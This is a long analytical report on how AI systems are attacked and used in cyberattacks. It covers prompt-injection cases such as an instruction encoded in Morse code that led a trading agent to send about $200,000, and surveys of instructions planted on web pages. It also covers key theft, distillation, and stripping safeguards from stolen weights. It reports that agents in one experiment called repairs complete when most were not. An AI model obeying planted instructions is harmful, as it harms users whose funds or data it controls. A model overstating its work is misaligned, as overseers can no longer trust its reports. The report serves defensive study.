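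Some thieves get keys by attacking AI systems. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which revealed its keys for several developers' models. The criminal used the keys to continue the attack and tried similar methods from the same infrastructure on about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to do so failed.

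### Copying a model through its answers

Someone with access to a model can also copy part of its ability without taking any files. In a process called distillation, they send the model many questions, collect the answers and train another model to produce similar ones. Toner (2026) pointed out in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and that academics use distillation for research. It becomes a form of theft when a competitor does it secretly and against the developer's terms.

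In September 2026, US intelligence and security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Anthropic made similar accusations that week. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That averages at most about 860 exchanges a day per account, few enough for each account to pass as a busy customer.

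Distillation produces an imperfect copy of the original model. The copy learns only what the original's answers show, and it may not learn to refuse the requests that the original would refuse. An attacker could find a somewhat weaker model with fewer refusals more useful than the original.

### Stealing the model itself

A thief who steals a model's weights gains all of the model's capabilities. Criminals have begun to hold stolen models to ransom. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* reports several extortion cases in which criminals threatened to publish stolen models, prompts and research data.

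IT-Administrator reports that an attacker linked to China broke into North American research institutions to steal AI research, and that the attacker ran downloadable models in the institutions' cloud accounts to get around the blocks on commercial AI services.

A thief who steals a capable general model can use it to help attack people who have no connection with the company that lost it, whereas a stolen customer database mainly endangers the people listed in it. The database also loses some of its value when those people change their passwords and cancel their cards. A developer can cancel a stolen API key within minutes, but it can't cancel a copy of the weights. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

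A model's size does little to protect it from theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and the ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than that from a single technology company. Running such a model is harder because it needs many expensive processors, but a thief could use stolen cloud accounts for that too. An attacker gains little by stealing a model if a freely downloadable one can do nearly the same work. The danger is greatest when the stolen model can do something that no downloadable model can.

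## What the records show about harm over time

Laboratory tests and investigations of single operations show what attackers can do, but not whether the harm they cause is growing. Measuring growth requires counting the same kind of event in the same way for several years, and nobody has yet done this well for AI. Most of the useful records are only a few years old, and some mix attacks with accidents, or crimes with news stories about crime.

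### Instructions planted on web pages

Prompt injection through public web pages is the easiest attack on AI systems to count, because the planted text stays on the page for researchers to find. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 copy of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of such attacks. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems, found on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000.

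The study's headline figure of about 15,300 also includes some 3,300 instructions from two search engines for internet-connected machines. These are useful as examples, but not for estimating how common planted instructions are, because the researchers searched those engines only for pages containing the phrases.

Many of the instructions are copies. 54 templates account for 95% of them, and one template, an instruction for an AI system to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. The table shows the instructions' apparent purposes, and some had more than one.

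| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing text or personal information | 4,093 |
| Expose visiting bots, for instance by asking any AI to include a certain word | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secret data | 13 |

The site operators had planted 78% of the instructions themselves. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but an operator who makes a data-collecting bot produce nonsense may only want to keep the bot away from the site's content. Hiding the text doesn't distinguish attackers from defenders either, since about 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors. Other people had more selfish aims, and in 48 cases the text promoted a job candidate, as in David C's CV example.

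A site owner's defence can also look like an attack. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese company had been sending AI agents prompts asking for data from the user's computer and for the agent's operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. Anyone counting planted instructions could reasonably classify the case as either defence or attempted theft.

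To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The study's most quoted figure, 8%, applies only to small models that received the page as plain text, without the formatting that would reveal which passages were hidden. Commercial models with secret weights followed the planted text in 5 of 800 trials (0.6%). Some of the other low rates make the models look more resistant than they were, because the models often failed to produce a usable answer when the page was long.

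In some trials, the model obeyed merely by switching to German, which did no harm. The models also had no tools, so the test doesn't show what an agent with access to email or payments would have done.

The study offers only weak evidence about growth. The researchers looked up old copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year before the search, 66% already contained a planted instruction, and the share rose to 77% six months before the search and 93% three months before. However, the earlier totals are too low, because the sample includes only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025 and leaves out those whose owners had deleted one by then.

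Google scanned several monthly copies of the web, which is a better way to measure change. It found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, but didn't publish the counts. The rise could easily be chance if the counts were as small as 25 and 33, but not if they were 25,000 and 33,000. The monthly copies also vary in size, from two to three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

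Most of the instructions Google found were pranks, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, or helpful guidance for them. The malicious ones, which included commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, were crude, and most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025. The security company Forcepoint found some instructions with a clearer criminal purpose, including one that specified a complete PayPal payment for any agent able to make it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

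None of these searches covers email. EchoLeak needed only one message to one employee, and such an attack leaves no trace in a public web archive. The searches also looked for known phrases, so they would miss an attacker who used new wording or showed the instruction only to AI agents.

### Confirmed losses from attacks on AI systems

The clearest thefts with a published sum involve Bankr, a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by typing ordinary sentences to an AI agent. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every account on X that interacts with its agent. One of those accounts belonged to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI.

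The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* describes how an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X in May 2026. Grok decoded it and published the result as a reply addressed to Bankr's agent. The agent treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent tokens worth about $200,000 to a stranger. According to a developer, 80% of the money came back. An earlier version of the agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr had not carried the protection over to the new version.

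Later that month an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the losses at $170,000 or more, while Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) mentions $440,000 in wallets linked to the attacker. Bankr promised to repay everyone. It blamed another manipulation of the link between Grok and Bankr's agent, but also told users to check their computers for malware. One victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone had logged into his account, and suspected that the attacker had obtained his wallet keys some other way. Prompt injection may therefore explain all or only part of the theft.

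The two thefts caused losses of between $370,000 and $640,000 before repayments. Other attacks on AI systems have certainly cost people something, but a stolen access key or a copied inbox is hard to value in money, and victims seldom publish their clean-up costs. The known total is tiny by the standards of cybercrime and probably far from complete.

### Reports of attacks made with AI

The record of attacks that use AI is much longer. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of reported cyberattacks in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI. It had 289 entries by November 17, 2026.

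| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 (45%) |

If reports kept coming at the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times as many as 2025. But the list's compilers warn that it counts what people noticed and wrote up rather than what happened. They consider the use of AI confirmed in 146 cases, about half of the total. Only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

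A single announcement can noticeably change the total for an early year. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, all dated February because OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed them together. Without that disclosure, the 2024 list would be almost a fifth shorter, even though the groups' activity would have been the same.

The growing share of attacks in which AI did some of the work is harder to explain by increased reporting alone, because a proportional increase in all kinds of reports would not change the share. The growth also fits the detailed investigations of 2025 and 2026, in which people handed over more and more of the work to AI. But security companies and journalists would rather write about an AI that attacks by itself than about a criminal who used a chatbot to polish an email, so the true share among all attacks made with AI is probably well below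 45%.

Each incident on the list counts once, however much damage it did. The list includes a failed attempt to imitate the head of Ferrari with a cloned voice. It would also add just one entry for an operation like the one in The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026), in which a single attacker used Claude and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and reach 400 million records on tax, patients, vehicles and voters.

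Even a good description of an attack often leaves out how much the victims lost. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* describes a hacker whose AI agents tried more than 1,200 websites from late September 2026 and got into those of more than 100 companies. That gives every factor in the formula for expected harm (the number of attempts, a success rate of about one in twelve and one victim per success) except the loss per victim. Reuters could not determine whether the hacker had taken any data. One victim, SharkNinja, said the affected site held only product support information.

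It is just as hard to tell how much of a loss is due to AI. Few investigators get evidence as good as they had on the ransomware gang Aur0ra, which left 28 of its conversations with an AI coding agent open to the internet. Even so, Business Standard's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* reports that Reuters couldn't establish how much the agent had helped with the break-ins. An analyst at Gambit Security, which found the logs, guessed that the agent made the gang 30 to 50 percent faster.

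Counts of AI-powered attacks are unreliable when the term is loosely defined. In September 2025 a report from the business school MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security claimed that AI powered 80% of ransomware attacks. Advania's *The rise of AI in cyber threats* summarises the objections: the report never defined "powered by AI", and some of the gangs it listed as AI users had shut down before 2023, when the study period began, including one that shut down before the first GPT model existed.

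### The FBI's first AI figures

The FBI runs a centre where people report internet crime, and its yearly totals go back to 2001. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first with a category for complaints related to AI.

| 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
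| Losses to investment fraud | $8.649 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Losses to business email compromise | $3.047 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Losses to ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

In business email compromise, criminals impersonate a manager or supplier to get a company to send them money.

Total losses in 2024 were $16.6 billion, so they rose by about $4.3 billion in a year. If none of the $893 million would have been lost without AI, and no AI-related fraud had occurred in 2024, AI would account for

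**$0.893 billion ÷ $4.277 billion ≈ 21% of the increase**

Both assumptions overstate AI's share of the increase. Some of these victims would have fallen for the same scam if a person had written it, and criminals were already using AI in 2024, when the FBI had no category for it. Based on the recorded figures, at least 79% of the increase has some other cause.

Losses were also growing quickly before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, then grew more slowly, doubling over the next three years. AI may have kept losses rising, but the totals contain no sudden jump that would point to it.

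The recorded AI figure may be much too low because it depends on what victims notice and mention, and they don't notice well-made fakes. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that when the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% did not know that anyone was scamming them. Such victims are unlikely to work out whether a model wrote the messages.

The FBI argues that many victims fail to recognise AI, because only $632 million of the $8.6 billion in reported investment fraud losses was linked to it. That is plausible, but the gap would be the same if most of these scammers used no AI. Gangs run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to send the messages, so they already had cheap labour and may have had little need for AI.

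The FBI's $893 million figure includes any complaint that mentions AI. A victim who put money into a fake company that claimed to sell AI software could count, even if people wrote the whole pitch. SecureWorld calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling", but strictly speaking it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for losses to scams that used AI.

The AI-related share of total losses could be much higher than 4%. If AI played a part in half of all investment fraud, and the other AI-related figures are right, it would be about 22%. That would be the share of losses in which AI played a part, not the share it caused.

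The average loss in AI-related complaints is about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Much of this gap exists because investment fraud, which costs victims far more than most other crimes, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment frauds alone, the average loss is about $145,000 in complaints that mention AI and $118,500 overall, a difference of 22%. Part of that difference may arise because people who have lost more write more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

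The FBI's figures cover fraud much better than hacking. Reported losses from AI-related complaints about ransomware, other malware, data breaches at organisations and networks of hijacked computers add up to about $6 million, less than 1% of the AI-related total. The FBI acknowledges that its ransomware loss figures are artificially low, because they normally leave out lost business and some companies report no amount. An operation like Snowball could do serious damage that doesn't appear in these figures at all.

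### Databases that mix attacks with accidents

The most widely quoted counts of AI incidents are broader still. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, gained 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The database includes cloned voices, scams, faulty chatbots and crashes of self-driving cars. Its editors group press reports about the same event into one incident, such as the 19 reports on a case in which criminals used a Tennessee meteorologist's likeness for sextortion.

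Researchers at MIT have used a language model to sort the database's incidents by type of risk and by whether anyone intended the harm. This helps separate attacks from accidents, which the yearly total counts together. But the classification has the same gaps as the database, and the model can misclassify an incident when the press report is vague.

The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage, and some of its entries describe surveys or studies rather than single events. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Target Majority of Organizations, Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Bitdefender, in which 59% of organisations said they had experienced AI-assisted attempts to deceive their staff. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) describes Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. One entry can therefore represent hundreds of attackers, some of whom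 may also appear in other entries.

The monitor also lists hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *AI Accelerates Cybersecurity Threats and Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) describes one such hazard, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and exploit software flaws, and notes that no harm had yet been reported. Hazards are worth tracking, but a count of "AI harm" that combines them with incidents will rise each time a company announces a more capable model.

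| Record | What one entry represents | What can raise the count without more harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Hacking Incidents | One published attack, successful or not | More disclosure by AI and security companies |
| FBI | One complaint that refers to AI | More victims who recognise or suspect AI |
| AI Incident Database | One alleged harm or near miss | More press interest, more editors |
| OECD monitor | One event in the news, including surveys and hazards | More coverage, more product announcements |

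Growth in use also affects these counts. Suppose that the number of people using AI doubled between 2024 and 2025. The AI Incident Database would then show this change in incidents per user:

**(362 ÷ 233) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78**

The number of incidents rose by 55%, but the change in incidents per user depends on how much the number of users grew. If it had roughly doubled, incidents per user would have fallen by about 22%. If it had grown by only 30%, incidents per user would have risen by about 20%. Growth of 55% would have left the rate unchanged.

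This adjustment suits accidents, where more use gives a product more chances to go wrong. It suits fraud less well, because people who don't use AI can still be deceived by a cloned voice. Their risk depends on how many criminals use the technology and how often, and harmless use by other people doesn't reduce it.

Press attention can have as large an effect. If journalists wrote up 10% of incidents in one year and 15.5% in the next, the database's yearly count would rise by 55% with no change in the number of incidents. Nobody knows the actual percentages. The counts are good evidence that many kinds of harm occur, and fair evidence that recorded misuse is increasing, but they can't establish a precise rate of growth.

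### What Verizon's 31% measures

Verizon's 2026 study found that 31% of data breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% in the previous year's edition. The figure covers all such breaches, regardless of who or what found the flaw or wrote the code that exploited it. A criminal running a ten-year-old script counts the same as an AI agent with a zero-day. The 31% therefore doesn't measure the share of breaches caused by AI, even though AI has become good at finding flaws and the study also discusses attackers' use of AI.

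The increase doesn't show that AI played a role either. Companies took longer to install patches that year, which would have given attackers more time with or without AI. The share of breaches that begin with a software flaw can also rise because other kinds of breaches decline. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 breaches, or 20%, begin with a software flaw. If the other 800 fall to 445 because companies protect their passwords better, the same 200 make up 31% of the total.

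AI may well have contributed to the real increase. To find out how much, investigators would need evidence from individual breaches, such as the attacker's prompts or the tools the attacker left behind. They would also have to judge whether the attacker could have exploited the flaw without AI.

### The largest losses so far

The larger sums in the AI Incident Database include $35 million that criminals reportedly obtained from a bank by using a cloned voice, and $75 million in proceeds linked to scam networks that were customers of a platform allegedly powered by AI. The second sum combines many thefts, and nobody has shown how much of it depended on AI.

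These losses are small compared with the worst losses from ordinary hacking. The NotPetya malware cost over $10 billion. In February 2025 thieves took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. This was more than 40 times the loss from the voice-clone fraud, and more than all the AI-related losses people reported to the FBI that year.

Attacks can also cause harm that isn't financial. In the Mexican case, the attacker gained access to 400 million records, about three for every person in the country, though one person can appear in several agencies' files. That access is a serious harm to privacy even if no one ever uses the records to steal.

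A single finding could also change the ranking. According to Bitcoinist, attackers took $280 million from Drift Protocol and $292 million from Kelp, two cryptocurrency services, in April 2026. If investigators tied either theft to AI, the largest AI-related theft would be about eight times as big as it is now.

Comparing the largest losses is unfair to the older technology, because its record is so much longer. The Morris worm spread in 1988, and almost 29 years passed before NotPetya. The record of attacks with modern AI covers about four years. If an AI-enabled disaster on the scale of NotPetya had a constant chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be:

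| Chance of a disaster each year | Chance of none in four years | Average loss per year, at $10 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | $100 million |
| 10% | 66% | $1 billion |
| 30% | 24% | $3 billion |
| 50% | 6% | $5 billion |

Four years without a disaster make a 50% yearly chance of one unlikely, but they barely help to distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance. At 10%, the average loss from these disasters alone would be $1 billion a year, more than the $893 million in losses reported in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025. No record would show any of that loss until the first disaster happened.

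The chance of a disaster has probably changed over time, too. AI did none of the attack work in the cases reported for 2024 but some of it in almost half of those reported for 2026. The quiet early years are therefore a poor guide to how likely a disaster is now.

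## Whether AI helps defenders enough to offset the added danger

Records of harm leave out the attacks that AI helped defenders prevent. In July 2025, for example, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. According to iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation*, only attackers had known about the flaw, and SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone could use it. But one success doesn't show which side gains more from AI, because attackers can search the same software with similar tools.

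### Two searches of the same software

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict, the growth often helps attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples is a border wall. Half a wall is of little use because an invader can go around it, so building the other half far more than doubles the protection.

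Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find a share *a* of them, while defenders find and fix a share *d*. If the two searches are independent, defenders will have fixed a share *d* of the flaws that attackers find, which leaves

**exploitable flaws = 100 × a × (1 − d)**

The table shows the result when AI improves both searches equally.

| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Of these, already fixed | Exploitable |
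|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 1 |

When attackers and defenders each find few of a program's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can still use most of what they find. As better AI raises the share of flaws each side finds from 10% to 50%, the danger almost triples. It then nearly disappears as the share rises to 99%, because defenders also find almost every flaw that attackers could use. Nobody knows what share is being found in real programs, because nobody knows how many flaws they contain.

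The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, that the stock of flaws is fixed, that both sides have equally good AI and that defenders repair flaws promptly. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought separate AI tools might be more likely than separate people to find the same flaws, which would help defenders. If both sides found the same half of the flaws, attackers would have no flaws left to use, rather than 25.

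Some evidence of such overlap comes from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), its developers have several times seen a researcher independently find a flaw that an AI tool had already identified. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up, because a flaw that one person has found may not stay secret for long.

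A larger test is harder to interpret. In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. It found 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that after ten days, 61 flaws had been patched, 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* counts the 61 among OpenAI's own discoveries. If all 403 flaws in these three groups were among the 948, others may also have known about up to 43% of what OpenAI found. But Hackaday treats the 403 as additional flaws, which would mean only that Linux had even more left to find.

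The stock of flaws isn't fixed either, since programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose they add 20 a year, and each year defenders fix a share *d* of all the unfixed flaws. The number left after each year's repairs eventually settles at

**20 × (1 − d) ÷ d**

The number of remaining flaws levels off at 180 if defenders fix 10% a year, 20 if they fix half, and about 2 if they fix 90%. A thorough search therefore still helps, even though new code keeps adding flaws. But if AI helps programmers write three times as much code of the same quality, all three figures triple.

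### Patches that arrive too late

A patch protects only the computers that have installed it. Since AI agents can now work out the flaw from the patch and write the attack, releasing a patch effectively reveals the flaw to every capable attacker. If a share *r* of computers install each patch in time, the average computer has

**exploitable flaws = 100 × a × (1 − d) + 100 × d × (1 − r)**

The first part is the number of flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't, and the second is the number for which defenders have released a patch that this computer's owner hasn't installed.

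| Share each side finds | Everyone installs in time | 90% install in time | 50% install in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 54 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

If only half of the computers get each patch in time, finding more flaws leaves users much worse off, and the later improvement almost disappears. Even if defenders found every flaw, the average computer would still have 50 unpatched ones.

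Organisations are taking longer to install patches, with the median time in Verizon's yearly study up from 32 days to 43. The study covers flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited by attackers. Organisations fully patched 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, SecurityWeek (2026) reports.

The cause seems to be a heavier workload. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys contributed to the study. The median time to close a case stayed at nine days, and organisations closed more cases than ever, but the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Four weeks after the government listed a flaw, 35% of the affected cases were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. Qualys sells tools for automating this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion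 that people can't keep up.

Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, measures the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025, meaning attacks began a week before the patch on average.

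That average could be −7 days even if most patches came before the attacks. For example, attackers might exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, which are the great majority. Hackaday reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November were on the government's list. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that organisations can prevent a lot of harm by patching a small number of flaws quickly.

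Defenders may have only a few days to patch a flaw before attackers exploit it. In August 2026, attackers who probably used AI broke into hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the campaign began four days after the flaws became public. An organisation that took 43 days to patch would have been exposed for more than five weeks.

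Delays can also arise before users have a fix to install. Anthropic reported a serious flaw in the Linux kernel, for which Claude had written a working attack. The kernel's developers fixed the flaw in mid-October, but Hackaday found that two major suppliers of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable on October 31. By then, someone was already scanning the internet for computers with the flaw.

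### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public because the safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

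Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were that serious. Fixing them was much slower. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, and 75 had been patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

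In November Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's totals with its public list of findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Entered on the public list | 7,349 |
| Of these, validated as real and distinct | 5,276 |
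| Of these, publicly fixed | 217 |

Only 0.6% of the possible flaws and 4% of the validated ones had a public fix. The list gained 15 fixes between September and November. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports and examined 34. He concluded that 19 were not security flaws and that six were real but minor.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already objected in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its claims. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic withholds the details because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. That reason is sensible, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking much of the programme.

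But the figure of 217 understates what defenders have achieved with AI. It can't include all the repairs companies make to their own products, because Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Firms that used another Anthropic model to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, and Hackaday credits AI for much of the increase. A company that owns its code and pays its programmers can evidently repair it much faster than a volunteer. Its customers then have more patches to install, which adds to the workload Abbasi describes.

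Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is trying to shorten the delay by letting paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished checking them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Customers who do so are protected sooner if the patch works, but a faulty patch could break their software or leave the flaw open.

### Proofs and withheld discoveries

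Defenders can also rule out some flaws without finding each one. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input within stated limits. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

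If 40 of the program's 100 flaws were memory errors and a proof ruled out all of them, 60 would remain. If attackers and defenders each found half of those, attackers would have 15 exploitable flaws instead of 25. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labor; verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. A proof covers only the property that somebody chose to state. One of the new proofs, for example, shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It would not stop an attacker who had stolen a password.

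On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that they told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

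In this case defenders had the strongest models first, and the discoverers could warn a government before any known attack. But two companies made such discoveries independently, so a third with a comparable model might too. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the affected cryptography, and how much it helps depends on how quickly they do so.

### An experiment with attack and repair

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) compares how well AI agents exploit flaws with how well they repair them. Because models may have read about well-known flaws during training, the researchers built five test environments around flaws with no published solution. Some were real flaws that they had reported privately but that were still unpatched.

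Seven agents had up to three hours for each task. The researchers scored each attack and repair from 0 to 1 with fixed tests, and a repair also had to keep the program working.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Agents scored higher on repair in two environments and on attack in three. Repairs and attacks are scored on different scales, so 0.5 for a repair isn't necessarily as good as 0.5 for an attack. The researchers chose software they knew well, not a representative sample. Still, the repair score was zero in two environments, which shows that agents can sometimes exploit a flaw that none of them can fix.

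The comparison on 209 publicly known flaws was also mixed. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited, 175 to 161, but that difference could be due to chance. On two sets of cryptographic tasks, average scores were higher for repair.

Heldt and colleagues then let attackers respond to repairs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which a defending agent changed the code. This may overstate how often the attacker got past a patch, because the attacker also won whenever a repair broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds in enough detail to tell whether a patch had been bypassed. The rounds were also not independent tests, because they came from continuing contests in which the attacker could read each patch.

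A separate check better shows how often a partial repair leaves a system open to other attacks. After a defender had stopped the original attack, at least one other attack succeeded in 92 of 524 tests (18%), some of them on unfinished repairs. The agents were also poor judges of their own work, since nine of the 12 repairs they reported as complete in the private environments did not earn full marks.

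This matters because *d* should count only repairs that work. Suppose both sides find 90% of the flaws, but a fifth of the defenders' fixes fail. Defenders have then fixed only 72%, and the number of exploitable flaws rises from 9 to 25. Human review can catch some failures, and OpenAI's researchers review every kernel patch before sending it out. But human review also limits how fast defenders can repair flaws.

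### Who gets the strongest models first

Glasswing deliberately gave defenders better AI than most attackers had. In the original calculation, if defenders find and fix 90% of flaws and attackers find 10%, attackers can exploit one flaw in 100. If defenders instead fix 10% and attackers find 90%, that number rises to 81 in 100. The second case could apply to a program whose maintainer has no time to look for flaws, and most small firms depend on some software of this kind.

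Access to the model has widened since April. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June. These organisations maintain software that billions of people use, so their repairs can also protect people without access to the model. The repairs don't cover software that a small company wrote for itself, such as a booking system.

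Defenders keep their head start until attackers can download a comparable model. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and made the weights public on November 4. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

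In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that finding a flaw mostly requires general skill at reasoning about code, which a model can learn without reading any examples of attacks. Removing this skill would also make the model worse at programming. If a developer leaves attack examples out of training, people who download the weights can train the model further on them.

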